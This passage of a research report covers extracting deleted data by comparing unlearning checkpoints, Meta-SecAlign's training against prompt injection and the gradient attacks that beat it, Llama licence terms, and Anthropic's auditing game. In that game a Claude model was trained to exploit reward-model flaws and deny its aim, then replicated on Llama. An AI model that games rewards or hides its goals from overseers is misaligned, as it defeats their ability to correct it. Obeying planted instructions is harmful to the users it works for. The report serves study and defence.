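The earlier model alone would predict "penicillin", which is a common allergy in the other records. The combined prediction is "latex", because that word lost most of its probability when the developer deleted the record.

The formula can also produce nonsense, because a token that is almost impossible under both models can still get a high score if one tiny probability is many times larger than the other. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues ignore any token that is less than one hundred-thousandth as likely as the most likely token under the earlier model.

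### How much text the attack recovered

Wu and colleagues mainly tested two small open-weight models, Microsoft's Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 2 7B. They used three datasets common in unlearning research. MUSE consists of BBC news articles, and TOFU contains questions and answers about fictional authors. WMDP is best known for testing hazardous knowledge, but the sentences in this experiment came from ordinary biology papers.

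The researchers made the earlier model by fine-tuning a public pretrained model on a whole dataset. They made the later one by fine-tuning the original pretrained model again, this time with a tenth of the dataset left out. This is exact unlearning of the fine-tuning data only, since they did not repeat the pretraining.

They then gave the attack the first half of each deleted passage or, for TOFU, the question. The table shows how often the output contained every word of the missing part in the right order. It includes two extra tests, one on medical notes and one on a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B.

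| Data | Model | Later model only | Earlier model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (MUSE) | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News (MUSE) | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers (WMDP) | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers (WMDP) | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
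| Medical notes | Phi-1.5 | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.3% | 1.8% | 5.5% |

Using both models always recovered more of the removed data than using the earlier one alone, and on news articles with Phi-1.5 it more than doubled the recovery rate. The gain was proportionally much smaller for Llama 2 on the same articles, probably because the earlier model had memorised so many of them. The gain also shrank when Wu and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 for longer, so that it memorised more.

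However, a company that published both checkpoints would expose a lot of deleted text even if nobody compared them, because the earlier model leaks text by itself. In five of the eight rows, it accounts for more than half of what the pair leaks.

The medical test most closely resembles a real privacy breach. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 1,000 fictional patient notes, deleted 100, and assumed that the attacker knew details such as a patient's name, birth date or visit date. They trained the model they tested for 11 passes through the data, compared with two or three in the main tests, so it had more chance to memorise the notes than a typical model would.

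The researchers also chose *w* for each model by checking which value worked best on the news articles. A real attacker could not do this directly without the deleted text. But the same values worked on the other two main datasets, so the attack does not seem to need precise tuning.

The comparison needs a later model that still works well. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, it raised recovery of the removed data from 7 to 12 per cent after exact unlearning, but only to between 7.3 and 9 per cent after six approximate methods. Most of those methods had badly damaged the model's general ability, so the difference between the checkpoints reflected the damage as well as the deletion. The comparison therefore increases recovery most when the developer has used exact unlearning, the most thorough form.

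Wu and colleagues tried two defences. First, they added unrelated text when retraining to blur the difference between the models. Even ten times as much unrelated text as deleted text lowered the recovery rate only slightly. Second, they added random noise to the training updates, as in differential privacy. Enough noise lowered recovery to about the rate possible with the earlier model alone, but it left the later model barely better than the pretrained model they started from.

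Researchers have found the same weakness in image models. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) includes tests on chest X-rays. Reconstructing a deleted image with access to only the original model gave an error of 0.208, and adding access to the unlearned model reduced the error to 0.064.

### Inferring training data from two sets of weights

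Wu and colleagues compare the models' predictions, and they need the start of each passage to do so. Someone with both sets of weights can also subtract one from the other, which can reveal something about the data that made them differ, even if that person has never seen any of it.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to find public documents that could replace the secret fine-tuning data. Training on a document moves a model's weights in a particular direction. The paper's method, SELECT, calculates that direction for each document in a large public collection and picks a set that would together move the original model's weights toward those of the fine-tuned model.

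Suppose a model has two weights, and fine-tuning changed them by (2, −1). A document that would push the weights by (1, 0) scores 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2, so it is a good candidate. One that would push them by (0, 1) scores −1, so the method does not select it. Because the right direction can change during training, Morris and colleagues repeat the calculation at several points on a straight line between the two checkpoints.

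Their main test used GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million weights, which they had fine-tuned on the AG News dataset to sort news articles into four topics. SELECT chose 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. A new model trained on these passages sorted 80 per cent of articles correctly, compared with 65 per cent for a model trained on randomly chosen passages and 88 per cent for one trained on the true data. The method did less well on harder tasks. With 14 categories, it reached 60 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for random passages and 88 per cent for the true data.

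SELECT finds text that has a similar effect on a model to the original text, but it need not be the original text. The chosen passages were hardly closer to the real news articles than random passages were (1.07 against 1.11 on the researchers' measure of distance between two sets of documents). The attack threatens privacy more if the public collection already contains the secret data, because it can then help to pick them out.

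*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, estimates the proportions of different kinds of text in the fine-tuning data. It creates intermediate models by blending the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning. At each of 15 steps, it measures how strongly samples from each category would pull the model toward the fine-tuned version. A small neural network then converts these measurements into percentages.

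The researchers fine-tuned two older models, BERT-base and GPT-2 small, on mixtures they chose themselves. For BERT, WARP's estimate of each category's share was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for the best rival method and 15.4 for guessing equal shares. For GPT-2, the corresponding errors were 10.4, 14.1 and 15.4 points. The paper's text says WARP's errors were 35 and 30 per cent lower than the best rival's, but the figures in its table give reductions of about 27 and 26 per cent.

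A competitor could therefore use WARP to learn something about a company's data recipe, which is more a matter of trade secrets than privacy. WARP needs sample text from every category it estimates, so it could not reveal a type of data that nobody had thought to look for.

Neither study tested unlearning, but the same reasoning should apply in reverse, since training on the deleted data would push the later model back toward the earlier one. This probably works only if both models started from the same pretrained weights. If the developer retrained from a new random start, the two models would organise their weights differently, and subtracting one set from the other would reveal very little. Wu and colleagues' attack compares only predictions, so it could still work after such retraining.

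### What these experiments leave open at production scale

The models in these text experiments are much smaller than the strongest open-weight models, which have around a trillion weights. The largest, Mixtral, has about 47 billion and was tested only once. Morris and colleagues tested models with up to 3 billion weights, and both models that WARP analysed have fewer than 150 million. The gain in the Mixtral test also came from few examples. The share of answers recovered rose from 1.8 to 5.5 per cent, which is an increase from roughly 7 to 22 answers on 400 of TOFU's 4,000 questions.

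Size may matter less than the kind of data removed. In all these experiments, the removed data came from a short round of fine-tuning on a small dataset. A production developer might want to remove a few documents from a pretraining set of trillions of tokens, and nobody has shown that comparing checkpoints would recover them. Wu and colleagues found that the share of data deleted made little difference, which suggests the attack might still work, but they varied that share only within a small fine-tuning set.

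Production models also go through several stages of training with different aims. Huang and colleagues call this an open problem for WARP, because a straight line between two checkpoints may poorly approximate such a complicated path. The evidence that removed data can leak is therefore fairly good when a company fine-tunes a model on patient records and later deletes some of them, but weak when it removes a subject the model learned in pretraining.

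### Unlearning claims for closed production models

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have reported an unlearning result for a closed production model. The nearest case is Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026. In the announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, Anthropic said that the model is worse at cyberattacks than Claude Mythos Preview and that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities".

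Anthropic did not call this unlearning, and reducing an ability during training is different from removing it afterwards. The company published test results for the finished model but not its weights. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi summarised the cyber results as similar to those of the previous model, Opus 4.6. That comparison cannot show whether the experiment worked, because the two models differ in many other ways. The informative comparison would be with a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the effort to reduce its cyber skills, which outsiders do not have.

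Companies that publish unlearning results have used open-weight models. IBM's *Teaching large language models to “forget” unwanted content* describes how researchers reduced a Llama model's toxicity score from 15.4 to 4.8 per cent without making the model less accurate at other tasks.

Some music companies make stronger claims. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) reports that AI firms say they can remove songs from a model after training, and that a new project, the Machine Unlearning Hub, tries to separate such claims from marketing. Part of the difficulty is that "unlearning" can refer to a change in any part of an AI system, including its filters, as FPF (2025), a privacy think tank, notes in a roundtable report. A company could block a song's title with a filter and call that unlearning.

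Until a company publishes an unlearning claim for a closed model, outsiders have no pair of checkpoints to request, so the risk of a leak cannot explain why any company has kept such a pair private. The risk is more immediate for developers of open-weight models, because their users may already have the checkpoint from before unlearning.

### Ways to show that unlearning worked

How much the leak matters depends on what the developer removed. With private records or a copyrighted book, the text itself needs protection. When the developer removes weapons knowledge, much of the removed text may come from published papers, and the greater danger is that anyone could use the knowledge still in the earlier checkpoint.

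A developer could release only the later checkpoint. This protects the data well after exact unlearning. In their tests, Wu and colleagues extracted at most 1.3 per cent of the deleted passages from the later models. It is much less safe after approximate unlearning. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that recovered 97 per cent of supposedly forgotten postcodes from an unlearned model's output scores. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026), Au, Kurmanji and colleagues studied methods that train a model to refuse questions about the removed subject. Using only queries and the data the developer had kept, the researchers identified every removed subject and reconstructed up to 95 per cent of the forgotten prompts.

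The later checkpoint alone is also weaker evidence that unlearning worked. If it fails a test on the removed data, outsiders cannot tell whether unlearning removed the knowledge or the original model never had it. They can still disprove a claim of unlearning by recovering the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found on three models that the unlearning methods that looked best before further training allowed the most knowledge to be recovered after it. Prompts alone may also recover knowledge. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft study in which models passed standard tests of forgetting but revealed the information when researchers changed the questions. The researchers recovered forgotten facts in up to 84.3 per cent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten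 Facts* (2026).

Another option is to unlearn invented data. A developer could fine-tune its model on fictional patient notes, unlearn some of them, and publish both checkpoints, because nobody would be harmed if the notes leaked. This would be good evidence for claims about deleting individual records, as long as the model had seen the fictional notes about as often as real ones. It would be much weaker evidence for claims about removing a subject such as virology, which a model learns from thousands of overlapping documents. The other barriers to release would remain, since both checkpoints would still contain the company's base model and everything else it had memorised.

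Researchers can avoid most of these problems by working with a model whose training data are already public. Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025) describes an unlearning study on Olmo, its own open model. Aravind Krishnan, one of the researchers, said that such studies would be "either infeasible or irrelevant" without models like Olmo. Comparing Olmo's checkpoints can reveal only data that anyone could already look up, but Olmo is only a substitute for a closed model.

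When a developer claims to have removed real private data from a closed model, it can give both checkpoints to a trusted examiner, who would compare them and publish the recovery rate but not the recovered text.

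## Meta-SecAlign: releasing a defended model under another model's licence

Publishing a before-and-after pair reveals much less when the earlier checkpoint and the training data are already public. Both were already public for Meta-SecAlign, two open-weight models that researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, trained to resist prompt injection. The researchers built the models on Llama, so anyone who downloads, changes or republishes them must follow Meta's Llama licences.

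In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read while working for someone else. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to send the user's contacts to a stranger. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is honest. Meta-SecAlign's defence is in the model's weights, so it does not depend on a separate filter.

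### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

*Meta SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) began by adding an input slot for untrusted data to Llama, which already had separate slots for the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and its own replies. The application has to put all outside material in the new slot, because the defence depends on untrusted text being marked.

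The Meta-SecAlign researchers built 19,157 training examples from a public collection called Cleaned Alpaca. They took instructions that came with some data and planted a second, unrelated instruction before or after the data. The undefended Llama then wrote two answers for each example, one following the user's instruction, which served as the good answer, and one following the planted instruction, which served as the bad answer.

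They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. For each example, the training tries to reduce this quantity:

*loss = −log σ(β × (g − b))*

Here *g* is how far the log-probability of the good answer has risen since training began, *b* is the same for the bad answer, and β is 0.1. At the start *g* and *b* are both 0, and the loss is 0.69. If *g* rises to 5 and *b* falls to −15, the difference is 20. Multiplying it by β gives 2, σ(2) is 0.88, and the loss drops to 0.13.

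The researchers left Llama's own weights alone and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. For a table of weights W, the adapter holds two thin tables, A and B, and the software adds their product to W:

*W_new = W + (α/r) × B × A*

The width of the thin tables, *r*, was 32 for the larger model. A table of 8,192 by 8,192 has 67 million weights, while A and B together have about 524,000. Training the larger adapter took seven hours on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, and renting them for that long would probably cost a few hundred dollars.

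The number α controls the strength of the defence. According to the project's instructions, by Chen and colleagues, a value of 8 gives the model as trained, and lower values blend it with the undefended one. At 0 the adapter has no effect, and the model is ordinary Llama. Anyone with the adapter and its base model therefore has both the undefended and the defended model, and can test every strength in between.

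### What the defence achieved

The larger model, Meta-SecAlign-70B, starts from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The table compares it with that model and with two closed models that Chen and colleagues tested through APIs.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign-70B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions that succeed, tool use (AgentDojo) | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Planted instructions that succeed, general instructions (SEP) | 99.7% | 4.0% | 52.6% | 74.6% |
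| Ordinary tasks completed, tool use (AgentDojo) | 59.8% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 92.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, web browsing (WASP) | 62.2% | 59.5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Attacks that succeed when the attacker uses the weights (AlpacaFarm) | 98.1% | 47.1% | Needs weights | Needs weights |

AgentDojo simulates an assistant that uses tools for banking, travel, office work and messaging. The drop in web-browsing success may be noise, since the percentages match 23 and 22 successes out of 37 tasks.

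It is odd that a security measure raised success on ordinary AgentDojo tasks. Undefended Llama often failed to produce a working tool call or repeated its calls in a loop, and the training happened to fix both faults. Chen and colleagues could not explain why, since they did not know the details of Llama 3.3's post-training. The gain did not carry over to two Qwen models or Llama 4 Scout. With the same recipe, attacks on those models succeeded much less often, but ordinary AgentDojo success fell by one or two points.

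The attack in the last row matters most for judging the defence. A program uses the model's gradients to search for a string that makes the model obey the planted instruction. This succeeded almost half the time. Chen and colleagues state that other researchers' search-based and reinforcement-learning attacks also defeat the model, and they conclude that prompt injection "is not solved".

### The argument against closed defences

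The first version of the paper, from July 2025, argues that closed defences hold back research. OpenAI and Google had already trained commercial models to resist prompt injection. But OpenAI had not published the code and data needed to reproduce its defence for a fair comparison, and nobody outside the two companies could run gradient attacks on these models without the weights. Chen and colleagues wanted attackers and defenders to improve their methods together in public.

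Their own results support the point about gradient attacks. A tester limited to AgentDojo's fixed attacks would have seen a success rate of 1.9 per cent and might have thought the problem nearly solved. The gap between 1.9 and 47.1 per cent is large, though it is not an exact measure of the value of having the weights, because the tests differ in more than the attack. No outsider can measure the equivalent figure for GPT-5 or Gemini.

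The point about comparison also holds, but less strongly, because Chen and colleagues were able to compare their model with closed ones by having a dummy tool return the poisoned data. They warn that the comparison is not like-for-like, because the closed systems may combine several defences.

Publishing the model also gives attackers a copy to practise on, and an attack that works on it might work on other models. This risk is real but smaller than for Anthropic's classifiers, because the adapter trains Llama to ignore some text and adds no dangerous knowledge. Anyone could also already download the undefended model.

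### The licence chain

Chen and colleagues first released both models under a non-commercial research licence from FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, but later switched to the Llama community licences, which allow commercial use. The *Meta-SecAlign-70B* model card lists the licence as "llama3.3", the same as its base model's. The card for the smaller model, *Meta-SecAlign-8B*, lists the base as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta licenses under the very similar Llama 3.1 terms.

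The models, the training code and the training data each have different licence terms. Most of the code is still under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. A company can sell a product that runs Meta-SecAlign-70B, but it would need permission, or its own code, to repeat the training for commercial purposes.

Cleaned Alpaca is a cleaned version of Alpaca, a collection that researchers at Stanford University made in 2023 by having an OpenAI model write instructions and answers. They restricted Alpaca to non-commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms did not let customers use its outputs to develop competing models. Chen and colleagues replaced the answers with ones written by Llama, but kept the instructions and the accompanying data.

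This case is limited as evidence about licences because Meta owns Llama. Its researchers did not need an outsider's permission to release a version of the model, whereas an outside group would have had to meet every condition in the licence first.

### What the Llama licence requires

Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* page includes the full licence. Anyone who publishes a derivative must supply a copy of the licence, display "Built with Llama" prominently on a related page, and keep a file with Meta's copyright notice in every copy. These requirements are tedious but easy to meet, and they also apply to the next person who modifies and republishes the derivative.

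Developers who release a model built on Llama must also put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. Meta did not follow this rule for Meta-SecAlign, and did not need to, because it owns Llama. Other companies follow it, at least formally. Cisco's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct* (2025) is a security model built on Llama 3.1, and its model card gives the official name as Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct.

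The naming rule also covers models that contain no Llama weights. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of a developer who trains its own model on text written by Llama 3.1. If the developer releases that model, its name must start with "Llama". A laboratory that used Llama to write a few thousand refusal examples would have to rename its model, so it might well use something else.

Meta's acceptable use policy could cause safety researchers more trouble, because it forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Read literally, this bans the fine-tuning attacks researchers use to test whether unlearning or refusal training lasts. The policy also bans creating malicious code and developing weapons, with no general exception for research. Meta invites researchers whose plans conflict with the policy to write in and decides case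 by case, so testing someone else's safety claim could require Meta's permission. In practice, researchers often run fine-tuning attacks on Llama models, and Che and colleagues published dozens of Llama checkpoints for this purpose.

The user threshold affects very few organisations, but some of them are among the most important. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before a Llama version came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse "in its sole discretion". Companies that pass the threshold after the release date are exempt. Google would need Meta's permission even to test Meta-SecAlign-70B internally. Fortune (2023) described the first version of this clause, in Llama 2, as a move to lock out rivals, and discussed TikTok's owner ByteDance as one of them.

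A licensee can later lose the right to use the model. A company's licence ends on the day it sues anyone on the ground that Llama infringes its intellectual property. Meta can also end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, who must then delete the model.

A much stricter rule applies to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Since Llama 3.2, Meta has granted no rights in these models to people living in the European Union or companies based there, although they may use products that contain them. Llama 3.3 70B handles only text, so the rule does not apply to Meta-SecAlign-70B. But the Llama 4 models are multimodal, so a company based in Paris could not legally publish a defended version of one.

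### How Llama compares with other open-weight models

Meta kept the notice file, the use policy and the user threshold in its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*. Several other developers now use Apache 2.0, the permissive licence that xAI chose for Grok-1. Anyone who republishes a model under Apache 2.0 must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed.

| Model | Licence | Name of a derivative | Limits on use | User threshold |
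|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | Must begin with "Llama" | Meta's use policy; no multimodal rights for users based in the EU | 700 million a month |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | Free choice | None in the licence | None |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Free choice | None in the licence | None |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | Free choice | A short policy that tells users to obey the law | None |

Google's older *Gemma Terms of Use* required anyone who published a derivative to include Google's use restrictions in their own licence as an enforceable term. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the move to Apache 2.0 and described the new terms as "well-understood". Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta also used Apache 2.0 for this newer model, which has 30 billion weights and came out in August.

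A researcher who starts a project today can avoid nearly all the Llama conditions by choosing a different base model, but this makes it harder to compare the work with earlier results on Llama. Chen and colleagues' tests suggest that this drawback is modest for this defence. On Qwen3.6-27B, their recipe cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 26.7 to 2.2 per cent.

### Llama 2's ban on improving other models

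Meta's early licences had a stricter rule. The Llama 2 licence prohibited using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 2 itself and its derivatives. Meta kept the rule for Llama 3 in April 2024 and dropped it with Llama 3.1, when it introduced the naming requirement for models trained on Llama's outputs.

The exception for derivatives allowed safety work on Llama itself. In October 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft published *Who's Harry Potter?*, one of the first attempts to make a language model unlearn a set of books. They started from Llama 2 7B Chat and released the result as Llama2-7b-WhosHarryPotter.

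Their method first trains a second copy of the model on the Harry Potter books until it is even more inclined to talk about them. Words that the second copy makes more likely are probably specific to the books, so the method lowers their scores:

*generic score = original score − α × max(0, second copy's score − original score)*

Suppose the original model gives "Hogwarts" a score of 6 as the next word, the second copy gives it 9, and α is 3. The generic score is 6 − 3 × (9 − 6) = −3, so an ordinary word such as "school" scores higher. The method also replaces names from the books with invented ones to find out what a model not trained on the books would write. Eldan and Russinovich then trained the original model to make these generic predictions, which took about one hour on one graphics processor.

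Every step used Llama to change Llama, so the ban did not prevent the work. It would have mattered if someone had wanted to use the second copy's predictions to make another company's model forget the books. Microsoft had far more than 700 million users and would have needed a separate licence, but as Meta's launch partner for Llama 2 it was well placed to get one.

In 2024 Aengus Lynch and other outside researchers tested the claim by comparing the released model with the original Llama 2, which was also public. The unlearning held up well on Microsoft's own measure of familiarity with the books, but the unlearned model answered questions about Harry Potter about as well as the original. Microsoft had published the checkpoint so that others could look for this kind of failure, and the Llama 2 licence did not prevent the release.

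### Publishing only the weight differences

The first Llama, released in February 2023, had much tighter terms. SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* lists it as available only for non-commercial research. Meta gave the weights to approved applicants, who were not allowed to share them.

In March 2023, researchers from several American universities made the chatbot Vicuna by fine-tuning Llama on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. To release it, they subtracted Llama's weights from Vicuna's and published only the differences. Only people who already had Llama could use the file, by running a short program that added the differences to Llama's weights to recover Vicuna.

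Releasing only the differences from Llama's weights let the researchers share their work without distributing Meta's model. It is less certain that this satisfied the law. A court might still have treated the differences as a derivative of Llama, because the researchers had calculated them from it, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. The approach also protected Llama less than it appeared to, because someone had leaked its weights online within weeks of the launch.

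Llama 2 made the workaround unnecessary. Vicuna's developers built version 1.5 on Llama 2 and published the complete weights with a copy of Meta's Llama 2 licence (Meta, 2023).

Meta-SecAlign's adapters are also weight differences, in a compressed form. Researchers now publish adapters mainly because they are small, and Llama's licence would let them publish the full weights too. But an adapter depends on a base model that its owner may withdraw. Meta no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B through its download page and directs people to Llama 3.3 instead, so anyone with an adapter for the older model has to get the base from another site.

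### Terms on outputs and training data

Developers also train models on text that somebody else controls, which adds to the problem of licences on weights. The service terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict customers from using outputs from these companies' models to develop competing models.

It is often unclear whether a safety checkpoint competes with anything. A university might have GPT-5 write 10,000 examples of polite refusals, train an open-weight model on them and publish the result. Its purpose would be to study refusals, but it would have released a general chatbot. The university could ask for permission, use an open-weight model to write the examples, or accept the risk.

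The terms are also a contract, so they mainly bind the customer who agreed to them. A researcher who downloads Alpaca from a public website may never have had an account with OpenAI. This helps explain why models trained on ChatGPT's outputs have circulated openly since 2023. Vicuna's makers did warn people using their online demonstration that both Llama's licence and OpenAI's terms for the data applied.

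A company does not face this problem when it tests a safety technique on its own model, using examples written by its own model. Anthropic, for example, generated the training data for its classifiers with Claude, and it can waive its own terms.

Data contracts may be a bigger obstacle for such companies. A publisher might let a developer train on its archive and serve the model to customers, but forbid the developer to release weights from which others could extract the articles. A hospital could set a similar rule in its agreement. One public example is MIMIC, a widely used American collection of hospital records. PhysioNet, which distributes it, tells researchers to treat models trained on the records as sensitive and to share them only through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the data.

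That arrangement controls who receives the model without forbidding its release. Commercial data contracts could be stricter, but most are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many prohibit publishing weights. A company that withholds weights for this reason could at least say that its contract contains such a clause, without naming the publisher or the price.

### How often licences block a release

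The public record suggests that licences usually attach conditions to a release and rarely prevent it. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists 2,835 adapters for the base model of Meta-SecAlign-8B alone. Cisco accepted an awkward model name, Vicuna's makers published the differences between its weights and the base model's, and Microsoft worked within an exception in Llama 2's licence.

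This record is biased because models that a company's lawyers blocked never appear on Hugging Face. Meta's terms have also imposed a few real prohibitions. Developers could not publicly release the first Llama's weights, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences prohibited using those models to improve others, and European companies cannot publish derivatives of Llama 4. Companies over the user threshold need Meta's permission, which it may refuse. But each of these rules applies only to particular models, and developers can now choose a capable base model without them.

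Model licences also have little to do with why companies withhold their production checkpoints. Anthropic owns Claude and OpenAI owns GPT-5, so neither needs another company's licence to publish the weights. They might need consent under their data contracts, though there is almost no public evidence of this. Another company's licence matters only if a developer repeats its work on that company's model, and then it mostly affects what the result is called, which notices it carries and who may use it.

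### What outsiders did with the checkpoints

People downloaded Meta-SecAlign-70B about 10,000 times in three months, according to the project's page. *Defense Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a November study from two Chinese universities, examines what happens when developers combine several defences against prompt injection. The researchers ran more than 26,000 trials, mostly on AgentDojo. They considered including the smaller Meta-SecAlign-8B for comparison, and got an unexpected result when they tried it.

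No planted instruction succeeded against the defended model in the researchers' tests, but the model completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. The undefended Llama 3.1 8B had the same results on the same tasks, so these tests don't show that the defence improved security.

The base model was too weak for this version of the test. Asked to read a file and follow the instructions in it, it wrote a plan in prose when the software expected a structured command, so no tool ran. An agent that can't use its tools can't carry out an attacker's instructions either. Chen, Li and colleagues therefore left the model out of their main comparison, and their result with it is not evidence for or against the defence.

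They could reach this conclusion because both the defended and undefended models were public. With a closed model, they would have known that the defended version failed at ordinary tasks, but not whether the defence had caused the failure. A related earlier method, SecAlign, did cause such a failure when Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, who developed it, applied it to Llama 3.3 70B. It stopped every AgentDojo attack but cut success on ordinary tasks from 59.8 to 6.2 per cent.

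Meta-SecAlign-70B would have been a better subject for the November study, since its base model can do the tasks. The study used the smaller model to stay within its hardware budget, because the larger one needs four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

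## The auditing game: a Claude experiment repeated on an open-weight model

Anthropic trained a Claude model to have a hidden fault so that researchers could practise finding it. Safety researchers call this a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Experiments on it measure how good the investigators and their tools are, not how safe Claude is.

A good substitute should be easier to find here than in the earlier cases, because checking a method of investigation might require only a model with a suitable flaw, while checking a product's robustness requires that product's weights. Researchers later repeated Anthropic's experiment on Llama, which gives a rare chance to compare a closed original with an open copy.

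### A Claude model with a hidden aim

Developers often train a model using a reward model, which scores answers as a human judge might. If the reward model has flaws, the model in training can learn to exploit them and get high scores for bad answers. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) describes an experiment with 52 fictional flaws of this kind. One was that reward models favour chocolate in recipes, even those for omelettes.

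The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on machine-written documents that presented the flaws as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The finished model also exploited the other five. The 52 habits are linked only by the belief that reward models rate them highly, so Anthropic concluded that the model had acquired a general aim of getting high ratings from reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit this aim. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called the work "a multi-month, somewhat difficult project" in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

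### What the four teams found

Anthropic gave the model to four teams of researchers who knew nothing about its training. After letting them investigate freely for a period, Anthropic told each team about one of the 52 habits and asked it to identify the cause and list the model's other habits with the same cause.

The three teams with the model's weights and a sample of its training data all gave the right answer. The fourth had only API access and failed despite extensive efforts, VentureBeat reports. Chatting with the model easily revealed odd habits, but their cause was much harder to find. For example, the model put chocolate in a sushi recipe and explained that the chocolate added depth of flavour.

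The best team succeeded after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features people can interpret. The team prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active features until one led to training documents about reward-model flaws. All three winning teams found these documents, a very small part of the data. They could then read the list of flaws or ask the model for it.

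The losing team lacked both the weights and the data, and Anthropic considers the data crucial, so the team's loss is a weaker argument for giving auditors weights than it looks. When Anthropic's researchers ran the best team's sentence through a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, they found the same documents without using the weights.

Access to the weights did help in a different test, in which the model wrote a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching the data for such a recipe turned up only other recipes, but the sparse autoencoder showed that features about reward-model flaws were active while the model wrote it. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to include chocolate.

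Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a real fault may not come with a small set of documents explaining it.

People cannot play the game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. In July 2025 Anthropic therefore had AI agents play it on the same Claude model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13 per cent of the time, and a system that combined the findings of many agents won 42 per cent. These rates may be too high, since Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agents. Outsiders could not run the same test, because they did not have the model.

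### The repeat on Llama 3.3 70B

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025). They released the model and its training data, which Llama's licence allows on certain conditions. The team included Samuel Marks, a lead author of the original study, so it had a head start over outsiders.

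The Llama team began with the same synthetic documents as Anthropic. Anthropic had then trained Claude on examples of the desired behaviour and used reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly writes answers, receives scores and adjusts. The Llama team replaced both steps with direct preference optimisation (DPO) because reinforcement learning can require complex infrastructure that has limited open-source support. DPO, which is also the method behind Meta-SecAlign, trains a model on a fixed set of better and worse answers.

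To make the preference data, the team sampled six answers to each prompt, four of them under instructions to please a reward model. A classifier scored each answer by counting the flaws it exploited. The team then paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest, and the training favoured the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

The last stage was adversarial training. Claude interrogated the Llama model over several turns, sometimes writing the start of Llama's replies and sometimes using knowledge of the flaws. The team then trained the model to prefer answers that kept the secret. The interrogations often produced confessions before this stage and almost never did afterwards.

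| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 52 invented flaws, with a tag before each document | The same documents, without the tag |
| Training to exploit the flaws | Examples, then reinforcement learning | DPO |
| Training to hide the aim | Reinforcement learning and adversarial training | DPO on automated interrogations |
| Exploits flaws left out of training | Yes | Yes |
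| Confessions when the model writes the user's message | 1.2% | Near zero |
| Confessions when the model continues a text about "the assistant" | 11.4% | Near zero |
| Extra tendency to exploit a new reward-model flaw described in the prompt | Rose by 11 points during training | Rose slightly, within the margin of error |
| Sparse autoencoder | Trained on the synthetic documents | A public one, not adapted to this model |
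| Game with human teams | Yes | No |

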